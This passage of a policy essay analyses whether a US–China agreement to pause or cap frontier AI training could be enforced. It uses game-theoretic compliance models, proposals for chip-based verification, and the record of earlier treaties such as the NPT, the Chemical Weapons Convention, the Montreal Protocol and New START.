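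If members lose the benefit when inspectors catch them cheating, their payoff from a failed breakout falls. A country then gets 2.8 by complying, 3.5 by cheating successfully and 1.0 by cheating and failing. The temptation falls to ln(2.5 ÷ 1.8), or 0.329, and the critical window to 4.93 months. If any cheating forfeits the benefit, the payoff from successful cheating also falls, to 3.2. This lowers the temptation to ln(2.2 ÷ 1.8), or 0.201, and the critical window to 3.01 months.

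The calculation assumes that providing the benefit costs neither country anything and does not affect the speed or danger of AI development. If one country had to pay for the other's benefit, it would gain less from the agreement and might refuse to join. The calculation also keeps Gan's cost of monitoring and assumes that the leader always has a 12-month window.

The agreement should let a country keep the benefit if it restarts in response to a proven violation. Suppose instead that a compliant country discovers a breakout but would lose the benefit by restarting. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 to it and restarting 1.0, so its threat to restart would be only just credible. If the benefit were worth more than 0.4, the country would prefer to wait, and its threat would no longer deter a violation.

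Under these assumptions, the timing of a lost benefit can matter as much as its size. A one-time delivery of chips is hard to take back, so it encourages countries to join more than to comply. A continuing supply is better because the other members can stop it when they discover a violation. Payments for work done in audited data centers come closest to the last row of the table, since a chip moved to a secret site immediately stops earning them. Losing these payments would be a small penalty for a secret project that needed few chips.

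Matched safety research already works like the last row, because a country that cheats ends the joint program and loses the added safety even if nobody detects the cheating.

### Shallow agreements

Governments could instead ask less of each other. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against reading too much into states' high rate of compliance with treaties. Many treaties are shallow, meaning they mostly require what states would have done anyway. Deeper agreements offer larger gains but also more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger punishments.

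Barrett's emphasis on a treaty's terms is compatible with this warning. Negotiators can increase the reward for complying or the penalty for cheating, but they cannot infer that states will keep hard rules because they have kept easy ones. If the United States and China declared every large training run for ten years, they would have shown that they could operate a monitoring system, but not that either would stop training when it was about to take the lead.

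A shallow agreement must still be worth the cost of inspections. Suppose, for illustration, that a declaration rule is worth 0.2 more to each country than no agreement, and that successful cheating adds 0.02. Inspectors would need to catch just 9% of violations in time, compared with 32% under the pause. But the countries would gain too little to justify much checking. At Gan's original cost of monitoring, the critical window would therefore be 12.9 months, and the rule would not be worth enforcing.

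Monitoring a declaration rule may not be much cheaper, since finding an undeclared training run can require the same search as finding a forbidden one. The rule therefore makes most sense if governments start with inexpensive checks, or if the equipment has other uses that offset part of the system's cost. Companies already buy confidential computing, which could help offset that cost.

### Testing Plan A

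AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, which includes a mutual pause from 2035 to 2040, but does not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal.

A five-year pause lasts more than three times as long as Gan's main example can support. If his equations are extended to month 60, with compute still doubling every six months, the window near the end is only about 1.2 months. Monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes to keep the agreement supportable until its planned end. Plan A could shorten the window further because it pauses at the level of top human experts, while Gan's example pauses when AI has just automated machine-learning engineering. In his model, AI that surpasses human experts makes research ten times as fast with the same compute.

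Plan A would also make the shrinking window harder to deal with by encouraging both countries to keep building data centers. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a member of the Plan A team, argues that extra compute would let developers use safer but less efficient methods. But it would also be "dry tinder" if the deal collapsed, since both countries could resume racing with far more chips than before.

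Under a proposal called mutually assured compute destruction, new American data centers would be built in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily reach them. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own centers before the other could seize them, and both would fall back on a smaller, agreed reserve of compute. A country would then gain much less from using its declared chips to break out of the agreement, which could give the other considerably more time to respond. The plan would not affect chips that a country had already hidden.

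A Plan A researcher estimates that China could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute to a competent secret project. That would be roughly 100,000 H100s today, about the size of the cluster used in the estimate for Grok 3. As the world's stock of compute grows, inspectors would have to account for a larger percentage of it to keep a hidden cluster below any fixed size.

The team does not expect these measures to make the deal secure. One co-author estimates a 50% chance it would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, or about 7% a year if the risk is constant. The post puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal, or threatening to, at about 20%. These are personal judgments, but they suggest Plan A's supporters consider political collapse a bigger danger than undetected cheating.

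This makes "trustless" a surprising description of the plan. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains the term as meaning that neither side can defect even if it wants to. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the equipment, the inspectors and the rules for settling disputes. He adds that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but not why it should keep accepting the agreement as power and technology change. In Gan's terms, an agreement can pass the deterrence test and still fail the participation test at its next review.

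*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A describes how each country could destroy the other's compute, but not how the two would decide what training to allow. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators consider dangerous, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The essay argues that governments would hesitate to give a rival the power to destroy so much of their economies without a better procedure for making such decisions. It also notes that radar can detect a missile launch, while experts may disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous. A country might even start the destruction because its own economy depended less on AI than its rival's.

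A member of the Plan A team replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better arrangement, but that openness and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the status quo. This may be true once both countries have joined, but before joining, each would weigh the risk of losing its data centers in an unrelated crisis against the gain from restraint. If the risk outweighed the gain, neither would sign.

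The essay and the reply also disagree about whether China would want the deal. According to the essay, a rising power only about eight months behind the United States probably wouldn't accept such intrusive terms. The reply concedes that China would have less reason to agree if it caught up, but argues that the United States would then have more. However, the agreement would be harder to enforce by then.

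### Verification alone or rules built into chips

Plan A and Gan's game both rely on governments to respond after a violation. Chips that blocked forbidden work would instead make some violations impossible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares the two approaches. It proposes adding to each AI chip a secure processor that could prove what the chip had done or enforce rules on it.

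With verification alone, the hardware would provide evidence of compliance, and other countries would leave the agreement if a member cheated. With built-in enforcement, the chip might block training of a model above a certain size unless the model passed safety checks. Changing the rules would require digital signatures from all or most members, so a country could not exempt its chips on its own.

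Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable than rules built into the chips. If a country found a way around built-in rules, its rivals' chips would still be restricted, and the rivals might need time to unlock them while the violator built up a lead. Under verification alone, the rivals could respond as soon as they discovered the breach.

In Gan's model, if a compliant country needs two months to restart, its agreement is supportable for only 10.9 months instead of 18.9. Built-in rules would have to make a breakout much harder to compensate for this slower response. They could do this if a violator had to tamper with every chip by hand, but they would fail badly if one software flaw let it unlock thousands at once.

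Aarne and Petrie support their argument with a simpler game than Gan's. They value a working agreement at 1, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. A country has no reason to defect first as long as

*V* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1

where *V* is the value of winning a race, *p* is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the first defector's chance of winning if it does not. With *V* at 1.5 and *p* at 10%, the agreement is stable if *q* is below 74%. Fast detection would keep *q* close to 50%, because the other country could start racing almost immediately.

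The result depends on how much a government values victory. If winning were worth 2, the agreement would be stable only with *q* below 56%. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that a state would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to a catastrophe. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the original limit would fall from 74% to 68%. Their model does not include the cost of monitoring, so it tests whether countries would comply but not whether they would pay for the system.

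By the same formula, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.08 from a race, slightly more than the agreement offers. It would join if the risk of catastrophe were above 17%, or if the follower offered concessions worth at least 0.08.

Verification alone also has a serious weakness. Every country keeps large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, countries could begin an extremely fast race using the methods it had prohibited. Rules built into the chips would slow a collapse, because a country that wanted to leave would have to make new chips or find a way to unlock the old ones. Such rules would also be better than verification alone if a violator could gain a decisive advantage within hours, before anyone could respond, though Aarne and Petrie consider that implausible at present.

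Governments could combine the two approaches. A country might hide chips by claiming to have lost them, and inspectors would have no way to disprove this. If chips needed regularly renewed licenses, like the electronic approvals that Belfield describes, governments could disable the missing ones and leave the rest alone. To limit the issuers' power, Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a license from any one of several major states. No single government could then shut down another country's data centers. But one of these states could keep its own missing chips running by licensing them itself, unless the agreement required a second signature.

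## How earlier inspection treaties rewarded their members

Governments have let foreign inspectors into reactors, chemical plants and missile bases, usually because they got something in return. These treaties are evidence of which rewards work. The lesson from each one depends on what members gave up, what they received, whether the other members could take those benefits back, and how well the agreement lasted under pressure.

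### Reactors in exchange for inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. All other members promised never to acquire any and agreed to IAEA inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. In return, they gained a right to civilian nuclear technology, some help in developing it, and a promise that the five nuclear-armed members would pursue disarmament. They also gained some assurance that their neighbors were not building bombs, and many members may have valued this more than the civilian technology.

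Suppliers can stop shipping fuel to a state that breaks the rules, and the IAEA cut its technical aid to Iran in 2007. But suppliers can't take back nuclear training, and few would try to take back a reactor. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed a similar bargain for chemicals, blamed Atoms for Peace, a 1950s program, for helping to spread reactors to Iran and North Korea. AI chips have the same drawback as a reward, since a country could later use them for a forbidden training run.

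In 2008, nuclear supplier countries exempted India from their export rules, so it could buy reactors and fuel without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons. India did accept inspections at its civilian reactors, but other governments could see that a country could stay out of the treaty and still eventually get the technology.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003 and later tested a bomb. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that no rush of other states followed. The NPT has no penalty for violations short of the treaty's collapse, so the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, and no member left the treaty in response. The later nuclear deal with Iran included its own penalty, under which sanctions would "snap back" if Iran failed to answer a complaint, and Iran could get relief again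 by correcting the violation.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal while Iran was complying with it. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Iran then came much closer to being able to build a weapon than it would have under the deal, and that many countries now doubt whether the United States is a trustworthy negotiating partner. A state has much less reason to comply if it can lose its reward because of another country's election, and not only for cheating. China would have to consider this before it accepted inspections in exchange for American chips.

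The NPT's inequality has limited inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had pursued a bomb alongside its declared nuclear work. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including undeclared ones. Joining is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought it into force, but Brazil has refused to take on further duties until the nuclear-armed states make progress on disarmament. Brazil had also kept inspectors from fully seeing its uranium centrifuges, to protect their design.

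The high uptake is encouraging, though most of those states had little to hide. An AI agreement would have to open the most advanced data centers in the United States and China to inspection, whereas the NPT lets its most powerful members choose which of their civilian sites to offer. The NPT is therefore better evidence of what Brazil or the United Arab Emirates might accept than of what the United States or China would.

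### What staying out would have cost chemical companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy their stocks. Its inspections also cover private industry, and the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* calls them the most extensive and intrusive of any arms control treaty. Congress had voted in 1985 to stop producing the weapons, so the United States gave up little military power by joining, and the burden fell mainly on companies.

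The Chemical Weapons Convention rewards its members with access to chemical trade that it restricts for non-members. It lists the relevant chemicals in three schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them. According to the OPCW, which carries out the treaty's inspections, members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members (OPCW, 2003). They may export the more common Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member only if its government certifies how the buyer will use them.

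Negotiators designed the Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on trade with non-members to put pressure on rogue states, but the limits would also have applied to the United States if the Senate had rejected the treaty. *Industry strongly supports CWC*, from the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, cited a Chemical Manufacturers Association estimate that $600 million a year in sales was at risk. The association's president, Fred Webber, warned in the working group's *Real deadline, real consequences* that the sanctions would come from the industry's largest trading partners.

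The $600 million estimate is a poor measure of lost sales. RPC's *Important Questions Remain* (1997), a Republican briefing for senators, reported that the association's latest upper bound was $227 million in exports, or 0.38% of the industry's total. Another $426 million in imports might be affected. Together these come to $653 million, so the $600 million may have covered all trade, including imports. RPC argued that American companies could make most of the missing imports themselves and might even gain overall.

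But the cost of joining was also small. At a Senate hearing, published as *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Commerce Department official estimated that 2,000 plant sites would have to file declarations. More than 90% of them would use a simple three-page form, and inspectors would visit about 40 a year. Kevin Kearns, who represented medium-sized businesses and opposed the treaty, put the cost of an inspection at between $10,000 and $500,000. Even at his highest figure, 40 inspections would cost $20 million a year, less than a tenth of the $227 million in exports at risk. This estimate leaves out paperwork, which the department expected to take a few hours per chemical and Kearns thought could take hundreds. It also compares a cost with revenue, and the profit on those exports would be much smaller.

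The industry had another reason besides trade to support the treaty. Webber told the senators that American companies already had to follow the world's strictest export controls on weapons ingredients, and that the treaty would hold other countries to the same standard. AI companies that want their rivals to face the same limits they do are in a similar position.

However, the gains and costs fell on different companies. Kearns argued that large companies favored the treaty because they could absorb the regulation and small ones could not. Webber replied that a third of his association's nearly 200 members had sales below $100 million. One witness, who owned a plastic pipe fittings company, had put off an expansion and written more than 10,000 letters against the treaty. Senator Joe Biden later said that the witness's company would not be inspected. An AI agreement with a vague threshold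 could similarly provoke opposition from companies it would never affect.

### How the industry protected its secrets

The chemical companies had helped to write the inspection rules and then tested them repeatedly in real plants. Their top priority was protecting business secrets. Each plant due for regular inspections could help draft an agreement on where inspectors could go and what they could see. The government could also reject individual inspectors, and its officials would manage inspectors' access during a surprise inspection.

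Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, doubted that these protections were enough. In a mock inspection of a rocket-propellant plant, analysts had worked out classified details of the ingredients and production process from samples taken outside the building. She added that an inspector could collect a sample with a device disguised as a pen. The Commerce official answered that government escorts had procedures to limit what inspectors learned from their equipment, but did not address hidden sampling devices. Bailey's evidence shows that the protections could fail, but the companies whose secrets were at stake had seen the tests and still supported the treaty.

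The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. The US government still has to certify to Congress every year whether the treaty's limits on the most dangerous chemicals significantly harm American companies. Officials ask the companies for comments first, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *trade impact of chemical weapons convention under review*. An AI agreement could include a similar review to find out whether monitoring had begun to harm companies more than it helped them.

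The Chemical Weapons Convention has survived serious violations. The United States and Russia both missed their deadlines for destroying their stockpiles and received extensions. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and other members suspended its voting rights in 2021. Egel and Vaynman note that Syria's attacks did not lead many other members to break the ban. Most members did not want chemical weapons anyway, so their compliance is weaker evidence of how an AI agreement would fare after one member had gained something the others wanted.

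### Why the biological protocol failed

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspections. In 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001 (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained the rejection in detail in Geneva (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

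Mahley mainly argued that the chemical treaty was the wrong model for biological weapons. For economic reasons, only a small number of chemical plants produce key weapons ingredients. These materials are so corrosive and toxic that the plants are recognizable, so an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. But almost any biological facility of some size could be diverted to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed often. Members would therefore declare a nearly random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat.

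The protocol also put more at risk. The United States had the largest declared program for defending against biological weapons and did not want to show rivals how it worked. Drug and biotechnology companies could lose secrets if inspectors saw even the layout of a production line. The draft let companies withhold such information, but Mahley feared that doing so would make them look guilty. The American drug makers' association opposed routine visits, while the chemical makers' association had campaigned for them.

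The protocol also offered the United States nothing to make up for this. Some countries wanted members exempted from the export controls that Western governments used to keep weapons technology from spreading. Washington saw those controls as part of its protection, so the reward that would have attracted other states made the protocol worse for the United States. Chip sales could cause the same conflict in an AI agreement, because the sales that would attract China are the ones many in Washington consider dangerous.

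Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. Mahley's objection that inspectors would spend most of their time in innocent places is weak, because the same is true of nearly every inspection system, including the chemical one he praised. His point about recognizable sites is stronger. The other governments could have finished the protocol by themselves, but Rissanen (2001), in *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward*, reported that they would not do so without the United States, so one powerful state's refusal was enough to stop it.

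Data centers could resemble either case, depending on the threshold. Sites with tens of thousands of AI chips are few and easy to recognize, like the chemical plants. Clusters of a few hundred chips are more like Mahley's laboratories, because they are common, change quickly and look like ordinary businesses. As better algorithms force governments to lower the threshold, an AI agreement that starts out like the chemical treaty could become more like the biological protocol.

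### Trade, money and substitutes for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best record of these agreements, though it has no international inspectors. Members gave up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans, and later gave up similar substances. Every country would benefit from a repaired ozone layer whether or not it joined, so negotiators added rewards that only members would get.

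Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading CFCs with non-members and restricted trade in some products that contained them. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer suppliers and customers. Barrett, whose work on self-enforcing treaties Gan uses, regards these trade restrictions as central to the protocol's success. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply, and from 1991 a fund paid for the added cost of switching. Because the fund approves money gradually, the richer members can withhold some from a country that falls behind.

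CFC producers had a reason to cooperate once a ban looked likely. DuPont, the largest producer, was well placed to sell substitutes, and rules that covered every country would keep competitors from undercutting those substitutes with CFCs. These incentives turned DuPont from a powerful opponent into a supporter. Customers could still buy refrigerators, so politicians did not have to ask much of them.

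The protocol also solved an easier problem than it might seem. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in long-term benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, the benefits would still have been more than $1.3 trillion. By this estimate, the country was better off complying whatever others did. Gan's use of Montreal against pessimists such as Koonin is only partly convincing, because the American government never had the temptation to cheat that defines a prisoner's dilemma.

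Russia failed to end CFC production on time under the Montreal Protocol in the 1990s. The other members limited its exports and helped to arrange funding to close its factories, and it complied a few years later. In 2018, scientists found from air samples that somebody was producing a banned CFC again, and researchers traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. Scientists had detected the violation without entering a factory. A secret training run leaves no such trace, apart from the heat and power use of a large cluster, so an AI agreement would have to rely on inspections to detect cheating.

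### Inspection as its own reward

The START treaties gave the United States and Russia information about each other's nuclear forces, rather than trade or money. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country shared data on its own forces and accepted up to 18 inspections a year in return for the same access to the other's forces. This is the closest precedent for an agreement between the United States and China, and the one Shavit had in mind.

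Information from treaty inspections is useful even when the other side cheats. Egel and Vaynman cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over each other's territory. The United States had suspected Russian violations since at least 2010, but still found the flights critical for dealing with Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014. A government can also show evidence from a treaty to allies and opponents without revealing its spies' methods. Inspectors' findings about AI chips would have this advantage over intelligence reports.

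Either country could withdraw the benefit by refusing inspectors, but it would lose its own access too. That loss was not enough to deter Russia. The two countries paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, though both countries said they were still observing the treaty's limits.

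The limits could outlast the inspections because missiles and submarines take years to build and many are visible to satellites. In three years without inspections, AI would change far more than those arsenals. Compute would grow 64-fold in that time if it doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, and almost 11-fold at the slower rate of 2.2-fold a year that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI.

New START expired in February 2026. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that Russia was willing to keep to the limits for a time, but the United States wanted a new agreement that included China. Trump called the treaty a "bad deal", and a State Department official said a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. American officials had come to value the limit on Russia less because China was building up its forces and the treaty did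 not limit them.

China's refusal is also easy to understand. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. A cap at current levels would keep China in third place, and an equal cap would require the other two to give up most of their weapons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks at their November summit in Shenzhen, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

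China could object to a cap on AI for the same reason, though it is less far behind in AI than in warheads. The United States could also lose interest in a two-country AI agreement if a third country approached the frontier, though none is as close to it now as China was to becoming a major nuclear power.

Leaders may also have to make concessions to win support at home. Perkovich writes that American presidents usually need military leaders' approval for arms control and win it by funding other weapons. In 1972, Senator Stuart Symington complained that the SALT talks had become a way to push Congress into spending more on arms. A president who wanted a cap on training runs might have to promise the Pentagon more chips for running existing models, which would let the country exceed the cap faster if it later broke the agreement.

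### Which rewards AI could copy

| Reward | Who received it | Closest counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what rivals are doing | Members of New START and the NPT | Verified reports on training runs | The information loses its value within months |
| Civilian technology | NPT members without nuclear weapons | Chips and access to advanced models | The leading powers already have both |
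| Trade closed to outsiders | Members of the chemical and ozone treaties | Chips, chipmaking machines and cloud services | A few countries control the supply |
| The same rules for foreign competitors | Chemical companies | Training limits that bind every AI company | Companies lose future products |
| Payments for the cost of switching | Poorer members of the Montreal Protocol | Computing capacity and help using AI | The payments would not move Washington or Beijing |
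| A profitable substitute | Makers of CFCs | Safer models or wider use of existing ones | A substitute may not match a frontier model |

The largest difference between the Montreal Protocol and a cap on AI training is probably the lack of a substitute. DuPont could replace a banned product with one that did the same job. An AI company under a cap could sell more of its existing services, but it could not offer customers the abilities of a larger model it wasn't allowed to train. If developers found a safer way to reach the same abilities, a rule requiring safety measures would resemble the Montreal Protocol much more closely than a pause would.

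Chips could play the role that chemicals played in trade under the chemical treaty, and that treaty suggests a use for them besides the one Belfield proposes. Once America's main trading partners had joined, American chemical exporters risked losing business if the United States stayed out, so they lobbied the Senate to ratify. The countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines could try to put similar pressure on Washington. Their risk would be much greater than that taken by the chemical treaty's members, because several of them depend on the United States for their defense. The amount the chemical industry stood to lose was also tiny compared with what AI companies expect to earn from larger models.

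### The treaties that never happened

These cases are a biased sample because historians study the agreements that governments managed to conclude, and governments are most likely to conclude agreements that require little of them. Someone negotiating an AI monitoring treaty who looked only at treaties in force would overestimate the chances of success.

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, explains why the right conditions for arms control negotiations are rare. Leaders must believe that failing to agree would be dangerous enough to justify concessions, and Cold War leaders believed this only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They must also avoid seeming too eager, or the other side will demand political favors in return. He doubts that another near-disaster would necessarily help, since it is not clear that Cold War false alarms made governments much more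 willing to negotiate. An AI accident may therefore not be enough to produce an agreement.

Selection bias makes the record a poor guide to how often agreements succeed, but comparing successes with failures is still useful. Many of the same states negotiated the chemical treaty and the biological protocol, with similar aims, so their different results are more informative together than either is alone. Vaynman and Volpe avoid part of the selection problem by studying every weapons technology, whether or not states agreed to limit it. By their standards and Mahley's, small AI clusters would be among the hardest things to control.

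Rivals can negotiate arms control even when relations are poor. Egel and Vaynman point out that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1987 missile treaty during a tense period, while the Soviet Union was still violating earlier agreements. The parties can also want different things. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that successful agreements have often served several aims at once. Supporters of the 1972 treaty on missile defenses hoped for disarmament, stability or an advantage over the other side, and some expected their benefit sooner than others. An AI agreement could likewise win over both officials who worry about catastrophe and officials who mainly want to slow China down, though China would need its own reasons to accept it.

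### An advantage that might last

The more serious objection is that none of these treaties required a great power to give up something that might have let it permanently dominate the others. The United States no longer wanted chemical weapons, and CFCs were not weapons. Under New START, each side kept enough warheads to destroy the other. If Russia had secretly deployed 100 extra warheads, it would have exceeded the limit by about 6%, and American submarines could still have retaliated. A state that wins an AI race might not face retaliation, especially if its models sped up further research.

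In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not accept the inspections, and the plan failed. The Soviet Union had little reason to open its territory to inspection while its rival still had the bomb.

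The American monopoly ended three years later, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. An AI lead could be just as temporary, particularly if methods spread from the leader as fast as Gan assumes. But governments have to negotiate before they know whether a lead will last, and one that expects a lasting advantage will bargain on that basis, even if it is mistaken.

Many countries capable of building a bomb gave up the option when they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa dismantled six finished weapons before it joined in 1991. But several of the most capable countries, including West Germany and Japan, had American protection against nuclear-armed neighbors. Nobody could offer the United States or China similar protection against a rival that had pulled ahead in AI. Each would have to rely on detecting a violation early enough to restart its own training runs.
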